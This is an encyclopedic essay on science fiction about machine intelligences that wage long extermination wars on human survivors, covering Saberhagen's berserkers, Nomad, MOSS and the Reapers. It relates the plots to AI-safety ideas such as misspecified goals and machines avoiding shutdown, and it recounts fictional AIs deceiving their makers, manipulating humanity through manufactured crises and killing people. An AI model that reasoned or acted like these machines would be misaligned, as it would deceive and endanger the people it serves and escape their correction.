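# Science fiction about a superintelligent AI's long war to exterminate the human survivors in space

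## What these stories are and which works belong

In one line of science fiction, a machine intelligence much stronger than humanity sets out to kill every human. The stories follow the people it has not yet reached, who live in ships, hidden settlements or scattered colonies while it hunts them for decades or even thousands of years. Novelists, television writers and game studios have used this plot since the 1960s.

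Alastair Reynolds's novel *Inhibitor Phase* (2021) begins with a scene typical of these stories. Miguel de Ruyter leads Sun Hollow, a small community that has spent forty years hiding in the caves of an airless world called Michaelmas. They are hiding from the Inhibitors, or "wolves", swarms of ancient machines. *Russell Letson Reviews Inhibitor Phase by Alastair Reynolds* (Letson, 2021) describes the machines as "dedicated to wiping out technological civilizations wherever they arise". When a human starship enters the system, the machines may notice it and then the caves, so de Ruyter flies out to destroy it on what Hachette Australia's *Inhibitor Phase* page describes as a one-way mission. The plan fails, and one passenger survives, a woman called Glass who had come to recruit him. Although no Inhibitor takes part, fear of the machines is enough to make one group of survivors attack another.

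Four conditions separate these stories from the much larger body of fiction about dangerous robots. The enemy is a machine mind. It is so much stronger than humanity that people would lose an open fight against its full force. It wages an extermination war, meaning that it aims to kill everyone rather than to gain land or subjects. The war is long and fought mostly in space. The survivors are the people left after the machine's first major attack.

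Few works cleanly meet all four conditions. Gregory Benford's *Great Sky River* (1987) comes close. In it, the Family Bishop has been on the run for six years, since machines called "mechs" destroyed its citadel on the planet Snowglade. *If Homer Were to Write Science Fiction*, a 1987 review in the Los Angeles Times, describes the enemy as a "technologically superior culture of intelligent machines" that took the planet from its colonists over a thousand years. The Bishops can still ambush and destroy a single mech. The machines in these stories are stronger over the whole war, but the humans win many skirmishes.

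The war in *Great Sky River* is long enough to qualify by either of the dates given for the novel. Hachette Book Group's page places it nearly 100,000 years after first contact with the machines, while Kleiner (2019), in *The Great Sky River Trilogy by Gregory Benford*, says only that it happens more than 28,000 years from now. The 2003 television version of *Battlestar Galactica* is a harder case because its fugitives run for only about four years. It qualifies if one counts the earlier war against the same machines, the Cylons, which ended forty years before the story starts.

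The word "everyone" must also be read loosely. Reynolds's Inhibitors attack species that have developed technology, and the Reapers of the *Mass Effect* games spare peoples who have not yet reached the stars, so a band of hunter-gatherers might survive both. This exception doesn't help the characters, who all belong to spacefaring societies.

### Home-made and alien enemies

Either humans or aliens built the machines in these stories. In *Man Against Machine*, an essay on Benford's novel, Brown (2018) also distinguishes "homegrown" robots from the machines of other races, and calls Fred Saberhagen's Berserker stories the most influential about alien machines. Saberhagen's berserkers are self-directing war machines that have outlived their builders and go on killing all life. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Berserkers* entry describes them as "implacably life-hating machines" and uses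 the name for the whole theme, as many readers now do.

Who built the AI changes what the story is about. If humans built it, the survivors' ancestors made a mistake, and the plot can explore who was responsible and why they did it. An alien machine arrives more like a plague, because another species made the mistake, usually one that died out long ago. Stories about human-built enemies therefore express the fear of runaway AI more directly than stories about alien ones.

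The Cylons in the 1978 series *Battlestar Galactica* are the soldiers of an extinct reptilian race, while in the 2003 remake they are humanity's own former servants. The strategy game *Battlestar Galactica: Scattered Hopes* (May 2026), the newest work in the table below, follows the remake. According to Gematsu's *Battlestar Galactica* listing, people made the Cylons to make life easier, and one day the Cylons "decided to eliminate their masters". Vernor Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992) mixes the two origins, since its enemy is an ancient power whose makers are unknown and which human researchers wake.

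### Works just outside the line

*The Killing Star* (1995), by Charles Pellegrino and George Zebrowski, is the closest work that doesn't qualify, and only because its killers are living aliens. They wreck Earth with relativistic weapons, projectiles that destroy by hitting at a large fraction of light speed, and then hunt down the people left in the solar system. Readers of this fiction bring the book up so often because the aliens' reasons for striking first would suit a machine just as well.

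The Borg of *Star Trek*, who first appeared in 1989, are part machine and far stronger than their victims, but they absorb people into a collective mind, where they stay alive and from which a few return. Two of the most famous machine wars in cinema, *The Terminator* (1984) and *The Matrix* (1999), take place on Earth, and the machines of *The Matrix* also keep most people alive as a source of power. The location shapes the rest of the plot, because on a single planet the survivors have few places to go and the machine is never far away, while between the stars they have room to hide and every move by either side takes years.

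Several works in the table are borderline cases. Vinge's Blight enslaves minds as readily as it destroys them. In the *Dune* prequels by Brian Herbert and Kevin J. Anderson, the computer Omnius rules billions of human slaves before it turns to extermination. Only some members of Dan Simmons's TechnoCore, a society of AIs, want humanity dead. *Horizon Forbidden West* (2022) takes place on Earth, but its enemy has already destroyed a human colony at another star and is now crossing space towards the people who are left. In the Chinese film *The Wandering Earth II* (2023), humanity flees on Earth itself, which giant engines are pushing out of the solar system.

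William Hilf's novel *The Disruption* (2026) may qualify later. According to Kirkus Reviews, it features a rogue AI called GAIA, the collapse of civilisation in 2064 and a surviving colony on a planet of Proxima Centauri. The book ends with "To Be Continued", so it stays out of the table until a sequel settles what GAIA wants.

### The main works

| Work | Year and medium | Machine | Maker | Who is left | Ending |
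|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fred Saberhagen, *Berserker* series | 1963–2005, stories and novels | Berserkers | Extinct aliens | Humans on many worlds | Open; the war goes on |
| Gregory Benford, Galactic Center series | 1977–1995, novels | Mechs | Older alien civilisations | A few hundred people on Snowglade | Refuge near the galaxy's central black hole |
| *Battlestar Galactica*, first version | 1978–1979, television | Cylons | Extinct reptilian aliens | One warship and a civilian fleet | Series stops with the fleet still in flight |
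| Greg Bear, *The Forge of God* and *Anvil of Stars* | 1987–1992, novels | Planet-killing probes | Aliens | Evacuees whom friendlier machines rescue | Their children destroy the suspected builders' star system |
| Dan Simmons, *Hyperion* series | 1989–1997, novels | TechnoCore | Humans | Many worlds, cut off from one another | The Core loses its hold on humanity |
| Vernor Vinge, *A Fire Upon the Deep* | 1992, novel | The Blight | Unknown ancient power; humans wake it | Scattered refugees | The Blight falls; its last fleet drifts light-years from the survivors |
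| Alastair Reynolds, Inhibitors series | 2000–2021, novels | Inhibitors | Ancient starfaring species | Hidden refuges and fleeing ships | Humans beat them back; a different runaway machine follows |
| Herbert and Anderson, *Legends of Dune* (prequels) | 2002–2004, novels | Omnius | Humans | Free worlds and enslaved ones | Humans appear to destroy it |
| *Battlestar Galactica*, second version | 2003–2009, television | Cylons | Humans | About 50,000 people in a fleet | Survivors and rebel Cylons settle on a prehistoric Earth |
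| Herbert and Anderson, *Hunters of Dune* and *Sandworms of Dune* | 2006–2007, novels | Omnius, returned | Humans | Scattered human worlds | A man takes command of the machines |
| *Mass Effect* trilogy | 2007–2012, games | Reapers | An AI that ancient aliens built | Most of the galaxy's peoples, under attack | The player destroys, controls or merges with them |
| *Horizon Forbidden West* | 2022, game | Nemesis | Humans | Tribes on a restored Earth | Open; the machine is on its way |
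| *The Wandering Earth II* | 2023, film | MOSS | Humans | Billions on a moving Earth | Open; the machine shows its hand after the credits |
| *Battlestar Galactica: Scattered Hopes* | 2026, game | Cylons | Humans | A small fleet of survivors | Up to the player; success means reaching the *Galactica* |

Aliens built the machines in all three entries that began before 1980, and in Bear's. Of the seven entries that began after 2001, six have machines built by humans. This is weak evidence of a change in what people feared, because the sample is small and two franchises supply four of those six. Human-made killers are also far older than the table suggests. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), the robots are made in a factory run by humans.

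### Three ideas behind the plots

A superintelligence is a mind that far exceeds the best human minds at almost every task, including planning and strategy. Fewer of the machines in these stories meet this definition than one might expect. Saberhagen's berserkers can sterilise a planet because they are enormous armed ships, and humans regularly outwit them. Letson classes the Inhibitors as "non- or post-sentient forces". Gamereactor's *Battlestar Galactica* review calls the Cylons of the 2026 game "super-intelligent machines", but they repeatedly catch a weak fleet and let it jump away. The Blight is a better example, as is Benford's Mantis on a smaller scale. The Mantis spreads its mind over several bodies, so it survives the loss of any one of them. The more seriously an author takes superintelligence, the harder it is to explain why any humans are still alive, since such a mind should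 have foreseen their escape.

A self-replicating probe is a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from local material. The idea goes back at least to the mathematician John von Neumann, whose work on self-copying machines was published in 1966, after his death. Starting from one probe, if every probe makes one copy of itself in each round, the number doubles each time and reaches about 275 billion after 38 rounds, roughly the number of stars in the Galaxy. The time needed to spread across the Galaxy then depends mainly on travel. The Galaxy is about 100,000 light-years across, so probes moving at a tenth of light speed would need around a million years to cross it, plus time for stops, and the Galaxy is more than ten billion years old. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) reviews this argument and the puzzle of why no such probes seem to be here. In 1983, the astronomers Carl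 Sagan and William Newman proposed one answer, that some civilisations built probes to prey on other probes. According to *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026), they also warned that unconstrained replicators could become "a dangerous infection of the Galaxy" and thought that wise civilisations might refuse to build them.

Self-replicating machines are nearly ready-made villains for a novelist because they need no supply line from home, and destroying one hardly matters while another is mining an asteroid two systems away. The *Benford, Gregory* entry in The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction describes the central conflict of the Galactic Center books as a universe-wide struggle between organic life and self-replicating machines, with the machines apparently ahead.

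Light lag is the delay in seeing or signalling anything far away, one year for each light-year of distance. *NASA's Voyager 1 Hits Historic One Light-Day Milestone* (International Business Times UK, 2026) reports that the spacecraft Voyager 1, which left Earth in 1977, reached the distance light covers in 24 hours on 18 November 2026. In *Voyager 1 will reach one light-day from Earth in 2026* (Strickland, 2025), project manager Suzanne Dodd says that a "good morning" sent at eight on a Monday would get a reply at about eight on Wednesday. Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun, is about 1,500 times farther away, so the same exchange would take eight and a half years. At its present speed, Voyager 1 would need some 75,000 years to travel that far.

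A machine that attacks a colony ten light-years away sees the colony as it was ten years ago, and any weapon it sends takes at least ten more years to arrive. Reynolds and Bear build their plots on such delays and keep their ships below light speed. Both versions of *Battlestar Galactica*, the *Dune* novels and *Mass Effect* let ships outrun light, which makes the war much more like a naval chase. In Vinge's novel, whether a ship can outrun light depends on which part of the Galaxy it is in.

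### What the list covers poorly

The table leans towards the United States. Americans wrote seven of its eight prose works, and a British author wrote the eighth. Both television series are American. The games are more mixed, with studios in Canada, the Netherlands and France, and the one film is Chinese. The table has no works from Japan, despite its long tradition of robot and space stories in comics and animation, and none from Latin America, Africa, South Asia or the Arab world.

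Eastern Europe produced related stories early on. In the Soviet film *Teens in the Universe* (1974), robots on a distant planet "improve" their makers by removing whatever seems to stop them being happy, including the drive to reproduce, and the only people left descend from the crew of an orbital station. The robots never intend to kill anybody, so the film fails one condition, but its survivors resemble those in almost every work in the table. In Stanisław Lem's Polish novel *The Invincible* (1964), a human crew faces a swarm of tiny machines that evolved on a deserted planet from the equipment of a lost alien ship. The novel has no long war, and the machines have no plan to hunt down humanity.

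Comics, radio drama and tabletop games are also absent, although berserkers were already available to players of the wargame *Starweb* in 1976. The only short fiction included is Saberhagen's. Coverage is probably thinnest for self-published online serial novels, a format that suits long wars against machines but that English-language reference works seldom cover.

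## Saberhagen's berserkers and where they came from

Fred Saberhagen (1930–2007) was a Chicago electronics technician who began writing seriously at about thirty. In *The Berserker Story*, Saberhagen (1977) recalls that he invented the berserkers in a hurry in the early summer of 1962, while writing a story about a device that could play checkers although it consisted only of a game board, some small boxes and a stock of coloured beads. He had set the story in interstellar space without much thought, and was well into it when he noticed that he had not yet named or described the menace his hero was due to destroy on the second-to-last page. So he typed a new opening paragraph about a vast, lifeless fortress whose long-dead masters had set it to destroy anything that lived.

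Frederik Pohl, who edited the magazine *If*, bought the story for $50 and ran it in January 1963 as "Fortress Ship". Saberhagen had called it "To Move and Win", and it was later retitled "Without a Thought". In his acceptance note, Pohl praised the ship but was less enthusiastic about the checkers. He pressed Saberhagen for more, arguing that a series would make him better known than the same number of unconnected stories. By 1977 there were eighteen stories in the series.

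### The checkers puzzle

In Saberhagen's *Without a Thought* (1963), two small human warships face a berserker almost as wide as New Jersey, half a light-year from the nearest sun. Only three ships attacking together have a real chance of destroying it, and the third is eight hours away. Until the third ship arrives, the two crews must stay alive and stay close to the berserker, because it cannot leap towards the defenceless colonies around that sun while they are near.

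Del Murray flies one of the ships with Newton, a trained alien animal that looks like a large dog with an ape's forelegs. The berserker has a beam that stops any brain, human or electronic, from planning or predicting, and the victim doesn't notice. After about two hours, the machine has to switch the beam off for about as long. When Del feels an attack coming, he has Newton chain him to his chair and fly the ship through a memorised series of manoeuvres. The password that frees him is the Gettysburg Address, because nobody under the beam could finish reciting it.

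The berserker then proposes a simplified game of checkers, played by radio on a small board. The commander of the other ship guesses that the machine wants to turn up the beam and try different settings while Del plays, watching his moves for signs that his mind has gone. Once it is sure, it will attack.

Newton can't learn checkers, but he can match a picture to a position on a board. The berserker has announced that it will always move first, so Del only has to prepare for the even-numbered moves. He works out the positions Newton could face, draws each one on a card and marks the best move with an arrow. Newton could play perfectly with these cards, but he would make the same move in the same position every time. A person learning a new game makes mistakes, changes strategy and improves, so the berserker would soon realise that it was playing an animal.

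Del therefore replaces the cards with a couple of hundred small boxes. The lid of each box shows one position, with an arrow of a different colour for every possible move, and the box holds six beads of each colour. On each turn Newton finds the box that matches the board, takes out a bead without looking and makes the move shown by the arrow of that colour. He leaves the bead out until the game ends. If he has lost, he throws away every bead he drew in that game, so moves that lead to defeat become rarer. Newton loses the first four games, then draws some and loses some, and finally draws every time. Recordings of Del's voice provide the conversation, with phrases such as "Get on with the game". When the third ship appears, the berserker has to turn the beam off and fight, and Del wakes up and fires.

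The trick works because the berserker sees only the moves and assumes that a player who improves must have a working mind. But improving at this game takes no planning or prediction, only a record of which moves came before a defeat, and the beads left in the boxes are that record. The beam cannot disable the beads because they do no planning. *Fred Saberhagen's Berserker*, a review on the blog Skulls in the Stars, calls the story essentially a Turing test, after Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by whether people can tell its conversation from a human's. Saberhagen reverses the roles, with a machine as the judge and a man who has to convince it that his mind is working.

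### Matchboxes and beads

When the commander admires the boxes, Del replies that the basic idea is "a couple of centuries old". In the real world it was about a year old. In 1961 Donald Michie, a biologist at the University of Edinburgh, described a machine called MENACE that learned noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe). His 1963 paper *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning* explains how it worked. Michie made one matchbox for each of the 287 distinct positions that the opening player can meet. Shaking a box rolled one bead to the front, and its colour showed which square to take. After a defeat Michie removed the chosen bead from every box he had used. After a draw he put each bead back with one more of the same colour, and after a win with three more.

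He also put more beads in the early boxes than in the late ones, with four of each colour for the first move and one of each for the last choice. He reasoned that the moves nearest the end of a lost game probably deserve most of the blame. Removing one bead changes the odds much more in a nearly empty box than in a full one.

Martin Gardner brought MENACE to a wide American readership in his *Scientific American* column, which *MENACE in fiction* (Scroggs, 2018) dates to March 1962. *How to build a game-learning machine and then teach it to play* (Gardner, 1962) also offered a version that readers could make at home. It needed only 24 boxes and played hexapawn, a game Gardner had designed with three pawns a side on a three-by-three board.

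Saberhagen mentions neither Gardner nor Michie in his essays on the series, so the case that he borrowed from Gardner depends on dates and details. Gardner's column came out a few months before Saberhagen says he wrote the story. Gardner drew coloured arrows on his boxes, as Del does, while Michie used a colour code for the squares. Gardner's robot always moves second, like Newton. Gardner also told readers that a matchbox machine should be able to learn checkers on a very small board but that chess was far beyond it, and Del says afterwards that he is glad the berserker didn't want to play chess.

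The closest match concerns randomness rather than the boxes. Gardner observed that if a machine's random choices depend on the decay of radioactive atoms, nobody can predict its behaviour even in principle. The people in Saberhagen's story believe that a berserker picks its tactics this way, and he explains the consequence in almost the same words. Any one of these parallels could be chance, but together they make it very likely that Saberhagen had read the column.

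| | MENACE | Hexapawn robot | Newton's boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game | Noughts and crosses | Hexapawn | Simplified checkers |
| Boxes | 287 | 24 | "A couple of hundred" |
| Turn | First | Second | Second |
| Beads per possible move | Four, falling to one | One | Six |
| After a defeat | Remove the chosen bead from every box used | Remove only the last move's bead | Remove the chosen bead from every box used |
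| After a draw | Add one bead to every box used | Draws cannot happen | No change |

Scroggs praises Saberhagen for explaining a learning algorithm correctly. The method is sound, but Newton learns too fast. Suppose a box offers one good move and one bad move. With one bead for each, as in Gardner's robot, a single defeat can remove the bad move for good. With six beads for each, the first defeat cuts the chance of choosing the bad move only from 50% to about 45%, and ruling it out takes six defeats in games that pass through that box. Gardner's much smaller robot needed 36 games, 11 of them defeats, to become perfect. Saberhagen skips over some of the play, but he mentions only seven defeats, and Del later holds up a box with no orange beads left.

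### The berserker as a weapon

At first, people in the stories know almost nothing about who built the berserkers. Saberhagen worked out the history later and summarised it for Rand (1997) in *Simply Fred Saberhagen*. Two living races were at war, and one of them built a machine to wipe out everything in the enemy's territory. The builders couldn't turn it off, so it destroyed both sides and moved on across the galaxy. Saberhagen likened it to Frankenstein's monster. *The Berserker Saga*, a page on his official website, puts the launch fifty thousand years ago.

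A berserker leaves some decisions to chance because its builders wanted a weapon whose tactics no enemy could predict and exploit. This means it sometimes throws away a winning position. During the first mind attack, it could have destroyed Del's ship but didn't. Saberhagen leaves open whether Newton's flying had deceived it or it was avoiding the predictable move. He calls it "half genius, half idiot". Del's side relies on chance too, since Newton has to pick his beads without looking so that he doesn't play as if following a set of instructions.

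The first berserker is old and badly damaged. Its hull has holes the size of Manhattan, and a thousand years earlier it would have swept aside the small ships it faces. An enemy that wears out would have been a problem for a long series, and by 1977 Saberhagen had given the machines secret automated bases where they repaired and improved themselves and built more of their kind. So the original idea did not include the self-copying that makes them so hard to defeat.

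Berserkers also bargain. In the first story, one speaks in a voice stitched together from recordings of human prisoners and promises Del that if he plays well enough, "I will not kill you right away". Saberhagen took this further in the second story, "Goodlife" (December 1963), whose title character is a man a berserker has kept since early childhood and taught to hate human beings. As G. W. Thomas recounts in Dark Worlds Quarterly, he begins to feel drawn to people when the machine captures a man and a woman. "Goodlife" became the series' word for people who serve the berserkers. The machines have orders to destroy all life, but they put off killing a servant who can help them destroy more of it. The servant gains a few more years at most, and the later stories treat such people as traitors.

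### Four decades of sequels

Most of the early stories appeared in *If*. The first book, *Berserker* (1967), links them through a narrator from the Carmpan, a peaceful alien race that cannot fight and depends on humans to do it. *Brother Assassin* (1969) uses time travel, and *Berserker Base* (1985) includes contributions from Larry Niven, Connie Willis, Roger Zelazny and others. *Berserker Fury* (1997) moves the Battle of Midway into space, with the berserkers in the role of the Japanese fleet. The last novel, *Rogue Berserker*, came out in 2005, two years before Saberhagen died.

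Saberhagen kept the series going by making no victory final. In 1965 Pohl worried that the story "Stone Place" would finish off the berserkers, but Saberhagen had no such plan, and the machines came back "as briskly as dandelions". He called this a divergent series and compared it to football seasons, where last year's result doesn't matter once the new one starts. In a convergent series, each book limits what the next can do, until the author feels trapped. The open-ended form suited him because he liked to change worlds from one book to the next.

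Critics have generally preferred the early books. The entry *Saberhagen, Fred* in The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction ranks the first several volumes as the strongest and *Berserker Man* (1979) as perhaps the best. It describes the books from 1981 onwards as "perhaps inevitably" weakening the original premise. The Encyclopedia's entry on berserkers suggests that the myth as a whole may be more powerful than any single story in it. Thomas calls "Fortress Ship" a very minor, old-fashioned puzzle story and thinks the series really begins with "Goodlife", whose force comes from emotion.

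The divergent form probably explains much of the decline. A war of extermination frightens readers when the next defeat could be the last, and after a dozen books they know it won't be. The stories also lean towards human victory. The reviewer at Skulls in the Stars found the first collection surprisingly optimistic for a book about the end of all life, because human courage and ingenuity keep matching the machines. The reviewer also criticised the book for treating women mostly as prizes for men to fight over. According to the SF Encyclopedia, the series tends to emphasise the idea that people thrive on challenge and that the berserkers have spurred human progress. This moral is odd for a war in which billions die, but it helped Saberhagen continue the series for forty years.

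### Earlier killing machines

Saberhagen at first believed he had invented the self-running war machine that nobody can switch off, but he later told Knowles (1991) that Theodore Sturgeon had used something similar years earlier in "There Is No Defense" (*Astounding*, February 1948). The Encyclopedia describes the story's "Invader" as a spaceship left over from an ancient interstellar war and programmed to wipe out organic life, which is very nearly a berserker. Arthur C. Clarke's "Against the Fall of Night", published that November, has a disembodied artificial intelligence called the Mad Mind, which seems to hate matter itself.

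Stories about armies of machines are older still. In Edmond Hamilton's "The Metal Giants" (1926), an artificial brain builds enormous robots and turns them on the surrounding towns. In Philip K. Dick's "Second Variety" (1953), the United Nations side in a war with the Soviet Union releases small killing robots that build themselves in underground factories, and the robots then develop new models that hunt both sides. Dick's machines are closer to the berserkers, because they too are built to fight their makers' war and go beyond that purpose.

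By then nuclear strategists were discussing weapons that could kill everyone. In 1950 the physicist Leo Szilard warned on American radio that a hydrogen bomb designed to spread long-lived radioactive dust could end human life. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), Herman Kahn imagined a "Doomsday Machine", a computer wired to sensors that would automatically destroy all human life if the enemy attacked. The threat would deter an enemy only if nobody could call the machine off, and Kahn rejected the idea partly because nobody could control such a device. Nobody can control the berserkers either, but their builders sent them out to attack, while Kahn's machine would act only in response to an attack.

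Saberhagen doesn't mention nuclear strategy in his 1977 essay, but the idea may have reached him through Gardner's column on matchboxes. Near the beginning of the column, Gardner reports the mathematician Norbert Wiener's fear that governments might hand their decisions to game-playing machines, which could push the world into a "suicidal war".

When Schweitzer (1979) asked in *Speaking with Fred Saberhagan* whether the berserkers expressed a fear of runaway technology, Saberhagen replied that he didn't think they represented technology at all, and that four billion people needed a lot of it to survive. He agreed that demons might be closer. In *The Berserker Series* (1980), he wrote that the machine had felt "not so much an invention as a recognition". In 1997 he told Rand that he was a technophobe "off and on", but his examples were a computer that scrambled his paragraphs and a modem that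 kept failing. There is therefore little evidence that Saberhagen, whose work gave this theme its name, feared intelligent machines, whatever readers have found in his stories since.

### The *Star Trek* dispute

In October 1967, *Star Trek* broadcast "The Doomsday Machine", in which the crew meets a huge automatic weapon that cuts planets apart and consumes the rubble as fuel. Captain Kirk guesses that someone built it long ago for a war in another galaxy, and compares it to the hydrogen bomb. Fans have often said that the episode was based directly on the berserkers. According to the blog Skulls in the Stars, Norman Spinrad, who wrote the episode, disputes this, but the blog gives no source for his denial.

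Dates alone can't show whether Spinrad borrowed from Saberhagen. At least fourteen berserker stories had appeared by then, most of them in a magazine Spinrad could easily have read. But Sturgeon had used an ancient killing ship in 1948, Kahn had made "Doomsday Machine" a familiar phrase, and Kirk's comparison suggests the bomb as a source. The *Star Trek* weapon also lacks most of a berserker's distinctive traits. It doesn't talk, bargain or take prisoners, and it shows no sign of hunting life for its own sake. Spinrad could have arrived at it independently.

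The evidence for a later borrowing is better. In Zelazny's contribution to *Berserker Base*, the berserkers' original enemies have built a weapon against them called a "qwibbian-qwibbian-kel". In the game *Mass Effect 2* (2010), a people at war with intelligent machines has a ship named the *Qwib Qwib*, and the similarity is unlikely to be a coincidence.

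## Why the machine sets out to kill everyone

Saberhagen's berserkers kill because their long-dead builders ordered them to. This is one of five common reasons writers give their machines.

| Motive | The machine's reasoning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| An order that outlives its purpose | Nobody has told me to stop | Berserkers |
| A damaged or merged instruction | This is what my orders now mean | Nomad in *Star Trek* |
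| A protective goal taken to an extreme | Killing them prevents something worse | MOSS, the Reapers, the Inhibitors |
| Competition for resources | They are in the way | Benford's mechs |
| Revenge, or fear of being switched off | They hurt us, or they will turn us off | The Cylons, Nemesis, Skynet in *The Terminator* |

Some machines have several motives at once, and some disagree among themselves, as the members of Simmons's TechnoCore do about whether people are worth keeping.

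Two arguments from AI safety, the field that studies how to keep advanced AI from doing serious harm, resemble these plots. One is about goals that people describe badly. In *Forget Skynet*, Rojas (2026) imagines a passenger who says "Get me to the airport as quickly as possible". Nobody has to tell a human driver not to steal a car or cut through a playground, but a machine that took the words literally might do both, and nobody could list in advance everything it mustn't do. Rojas quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who traces the danger to combining very capable machines with "humans who have an imperfect ability to specify human preferences completely and correctly". Researchers call an AI misaligned when its goals or behaviour differ from what its makers intended.

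The other argument is that the machine's goal hardly matters. Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, set out this argument in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later named it instrumental convergence. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more energy, materials and computing power, and a machine usually can't reach its goal if someone switches it off. A capable machine therefore has reasons to gather resources and avoid shutdown even if its makers wanted neither. People who need the same resources, or who could switch it off, become obstacles.

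Neither argument fits the berserkers well. Their builders wanted mass killing and described it well enough, but did not say when to stop or whom to spare.

### Nomad and the merged order

*Star Trek* broadcast "The Changeling" on 29 September 1967, three weeks before "The Doomsday Machine". The starship *Enterprise* answers a distress call from the Malurian system and finds all four billion inhabitants dead. Nomad, a cylindrical probe a little over a metre long, then attacks the ship with bolts that each carry the force of ninety of the *Enterprise*'s own torpedoes. Earth launched Nomad in the early 2000s to look for new life. It stops firing after Captain Kirk hails it, because it mistakes him for Jackson Roykirk, the scientist who built it.

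Nomad describes its function as "to probe for biological infestations, to destroy that which is not perfect", which Roykirk never asked it to do. Spock, the ship's first officer, joins minds with the probe and works out what happened. A meteor damaged Nomad's memory, and it drifted until it met Tan Ru, an alien probe that sterilised soil samples, which *Star Trek The Original Series Rewatch The Changeling* (2015) explains as a first step towards colonising planets. The two machines repaired each other and merged, combining Nomad's order to seek out new life with Tan Ru's order to sterilise. It is less clear where the standard of perfection came from. Roykirk had wanted to build "a perfect thinking machine", so Nomad may have begun to judge everyone else by the standard its maker had set for it.

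Kirk defeats Nomad by applying the test to it. He gets it to agree that it must sterilise anything in error, without exception, and then reveals that he isn't Roykirk. Nomad has therefore made three errors: it mistook Kirk for Roykirk, failed to notice, and failed to destroy itself for the mistake. The crew beam it into space just before it blows up. In an early draft, Kirk won by feeding it all the literature in the ship's computer. Torie Atkinson, one of the two reviewers in Reactor's *The Changeling*, asks why Nomad doesn't conclude that Kirk is imperfect and so must be wrong. It is a good question, because by then Nomad has read Kirk's medical files and concluded that he is as flawed as everyone else aboard.

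Critics disagree about whether the episode warns against building such machines. Eugene Myers, Atkinson's fellow reviewer, finds it hard to read any other way. Nerdist's *Mission Log 32 Episode 032 The Changeling* treats Nomad as merely a broken machine and points out that nobody in the story suggests Roykirk should never have made it. Nerdist's reading is more convincing because no human described a goal badly. Each probe was harmless while it followed its own order, and a collision produced the deadly combination.

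HAL, the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), is a closer match, because people wrote both of its conflicting orders. HAL has to give the astronauts accurate information but hide the mission's purpose from them. Rojas quotes an early screenplay in which Mission Control concludes that HAL's "truth programming and the instructions to lie" had created an "incompatible conflict". HAL comes to see the crew as a threat to the mission and kills all but one of them.

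Nomad also differs from the machine in Omohundro's argument, which would protect itself because it can't sterilise anything once destroyed. Nomad destroys itself as soon as Kirk convinces it that it has failed its own test. It also obeys Kirk when he tells it to undo a dangerous change to the engines. Myers is disappointed that nobody suggests reprogramming it.

### MOSS and the survival of civilisation

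In Frant Gwo's *The Wandering Earth II*, humanity is moving the Earth with 10,000 giant engines because the Sun will engulf it within a century. The world government bans a rival scheme, the Digital Life Project, which would upload human minds into computers. The government relies heavily on a quantum computer called the 550W, whose job, according to the scholar Ping Zhu, is to help manage the survival of human civilisation. The computer later calls itself MOSS, which is roughly "550W" upside down.

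An early scene shows how it reasons. Liu Peiqiang, an astronaut, applies for a post on a space station, hoping to get his wife and son places in the underground cities where people will shelter. The computer tells him that his best option is to make his father-in-law the boy's guardian, because his wife has 84.3 days to live. Zhu reads this as a calculation that maximises the extended family's combined lifespan. Liu loses his temper, but his wife later comes up with the same plan herself.

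In 2044 supporters of the Digital Life Project destroy the elevator that carries supplies into space. Years later an engineer, Tu Hengyu, loads the recorded mind of his dead daughter into the 550W, and the engines on the Moon explode, sending the Moon falling towards the Earth. Three hundred older astronauts volunteer to die setting off nuclear weapons on the Moon by hand. Before Tu drowns in a flooded data centre, he uploads a copy of himself, which helps start the Earth's engines in time.

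During the credits, MOSS tells Tu's copy that it caused all the major crises, including some that haven't happened yet. Peliplat's *Rating C+|The Wandering Earth II* translates MOSS as saying that it acted to overcome humanity's "obsession with history, the present, and the future", and that "the best way to continue human civilization is to destroy you". Zhu confirms the line about obsessions, but interprets them as self-interest and fear of other people, which the disasters force humanity to put aside.

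On that reading, MOSS is almost a benefactor. *The Ignition of Species Being*, a Marxist essay on the film, argues that MOSS has learned to control people by manufacturing outside threats, so that they work together instead of fighting one another. The essay suggests that the dying Sun may be one of those threats. When Liu asks his instructor if there is really a solar crisis, the instructor answers that there must be, because otherwise all the fighting would be for nothing.

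The plot only partly supports the benefactor reading. After the attack on the elevator, many countries abandon the engines and leave China to finish them, so the first crisis divides people. The reading also does not easily explain MOSS's remark about destroying humanity, which makes more sense if MOSS is trying to preserve civilisation rather than people. A civilisation might continue as records and digital minds after the last living human had died, and MOSS explains its plan to a man who now exists only as a digital mind. In *The Wandering Earth* (2019), which takes place later, MOSS is ready to sacrifice the Earth for the same reason, as Zhu notes.

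So MOSS is the closest example here of a machine with Russell's badly described goal. Anyone who asked a computer to preserve human civilisation would assume that the humans should stay alive, just as the passenger takes the playground for granted. But MOSS doesn't seem to have misunderstood. It explains itself by criticising human character, and it has studied people closely enough to predict them decades ahead. Such a machine would know what its makers meant and would have decided that they were wrong. The first part of *The Wandering Earth 3*, due on 6 February 2027, may show whether MOSS misunderstood its makers or disagreed with them.

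### The Reapers' war to prevent a war

BioWare's *Mass Effect* games (2007–2012) contain a more elaborate version of the protective motive. The Reapers are a fleet of thinking starships that lie dormant between galaxies and return every 50,000 years to destroy all spacefaring civilisations. For most of the trilogy nobody knows why. Drew Karpyshyn, lead writer of the first two games, modelled them on the elder gods of H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories, whose purposes people can't grasp.

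At the end of *Mass Effect 3*, the player's character, Commander Shepard, meets the Catalyst, the AI that created the Reapers. It explains their purpose, and an add-on released five months later, *Leviathan*, tells how it began. More than a billion years ago, a species called the Leviathans dominated the galaxy and watched one civilisation after another build thinking machines that turned on their makers. The Leviathans built an AI to solve the problem and told it to preserve organic life at any cost. It reasoned roughly like this:

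1. Every species that advances far enough will build thinking machines.
2. Those machines will eventually rebel and could wipe out all organic life.
3. Younger species can't build them yet, so the Reapers can leave them alone.
4. The Reapers must remove the advanced species before it is too late. They turn each one's genetic material into a new Reaper, which the Catalyst counts as preserving it.

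The Catalyst started with the Leviathans, who became the first Reapers.

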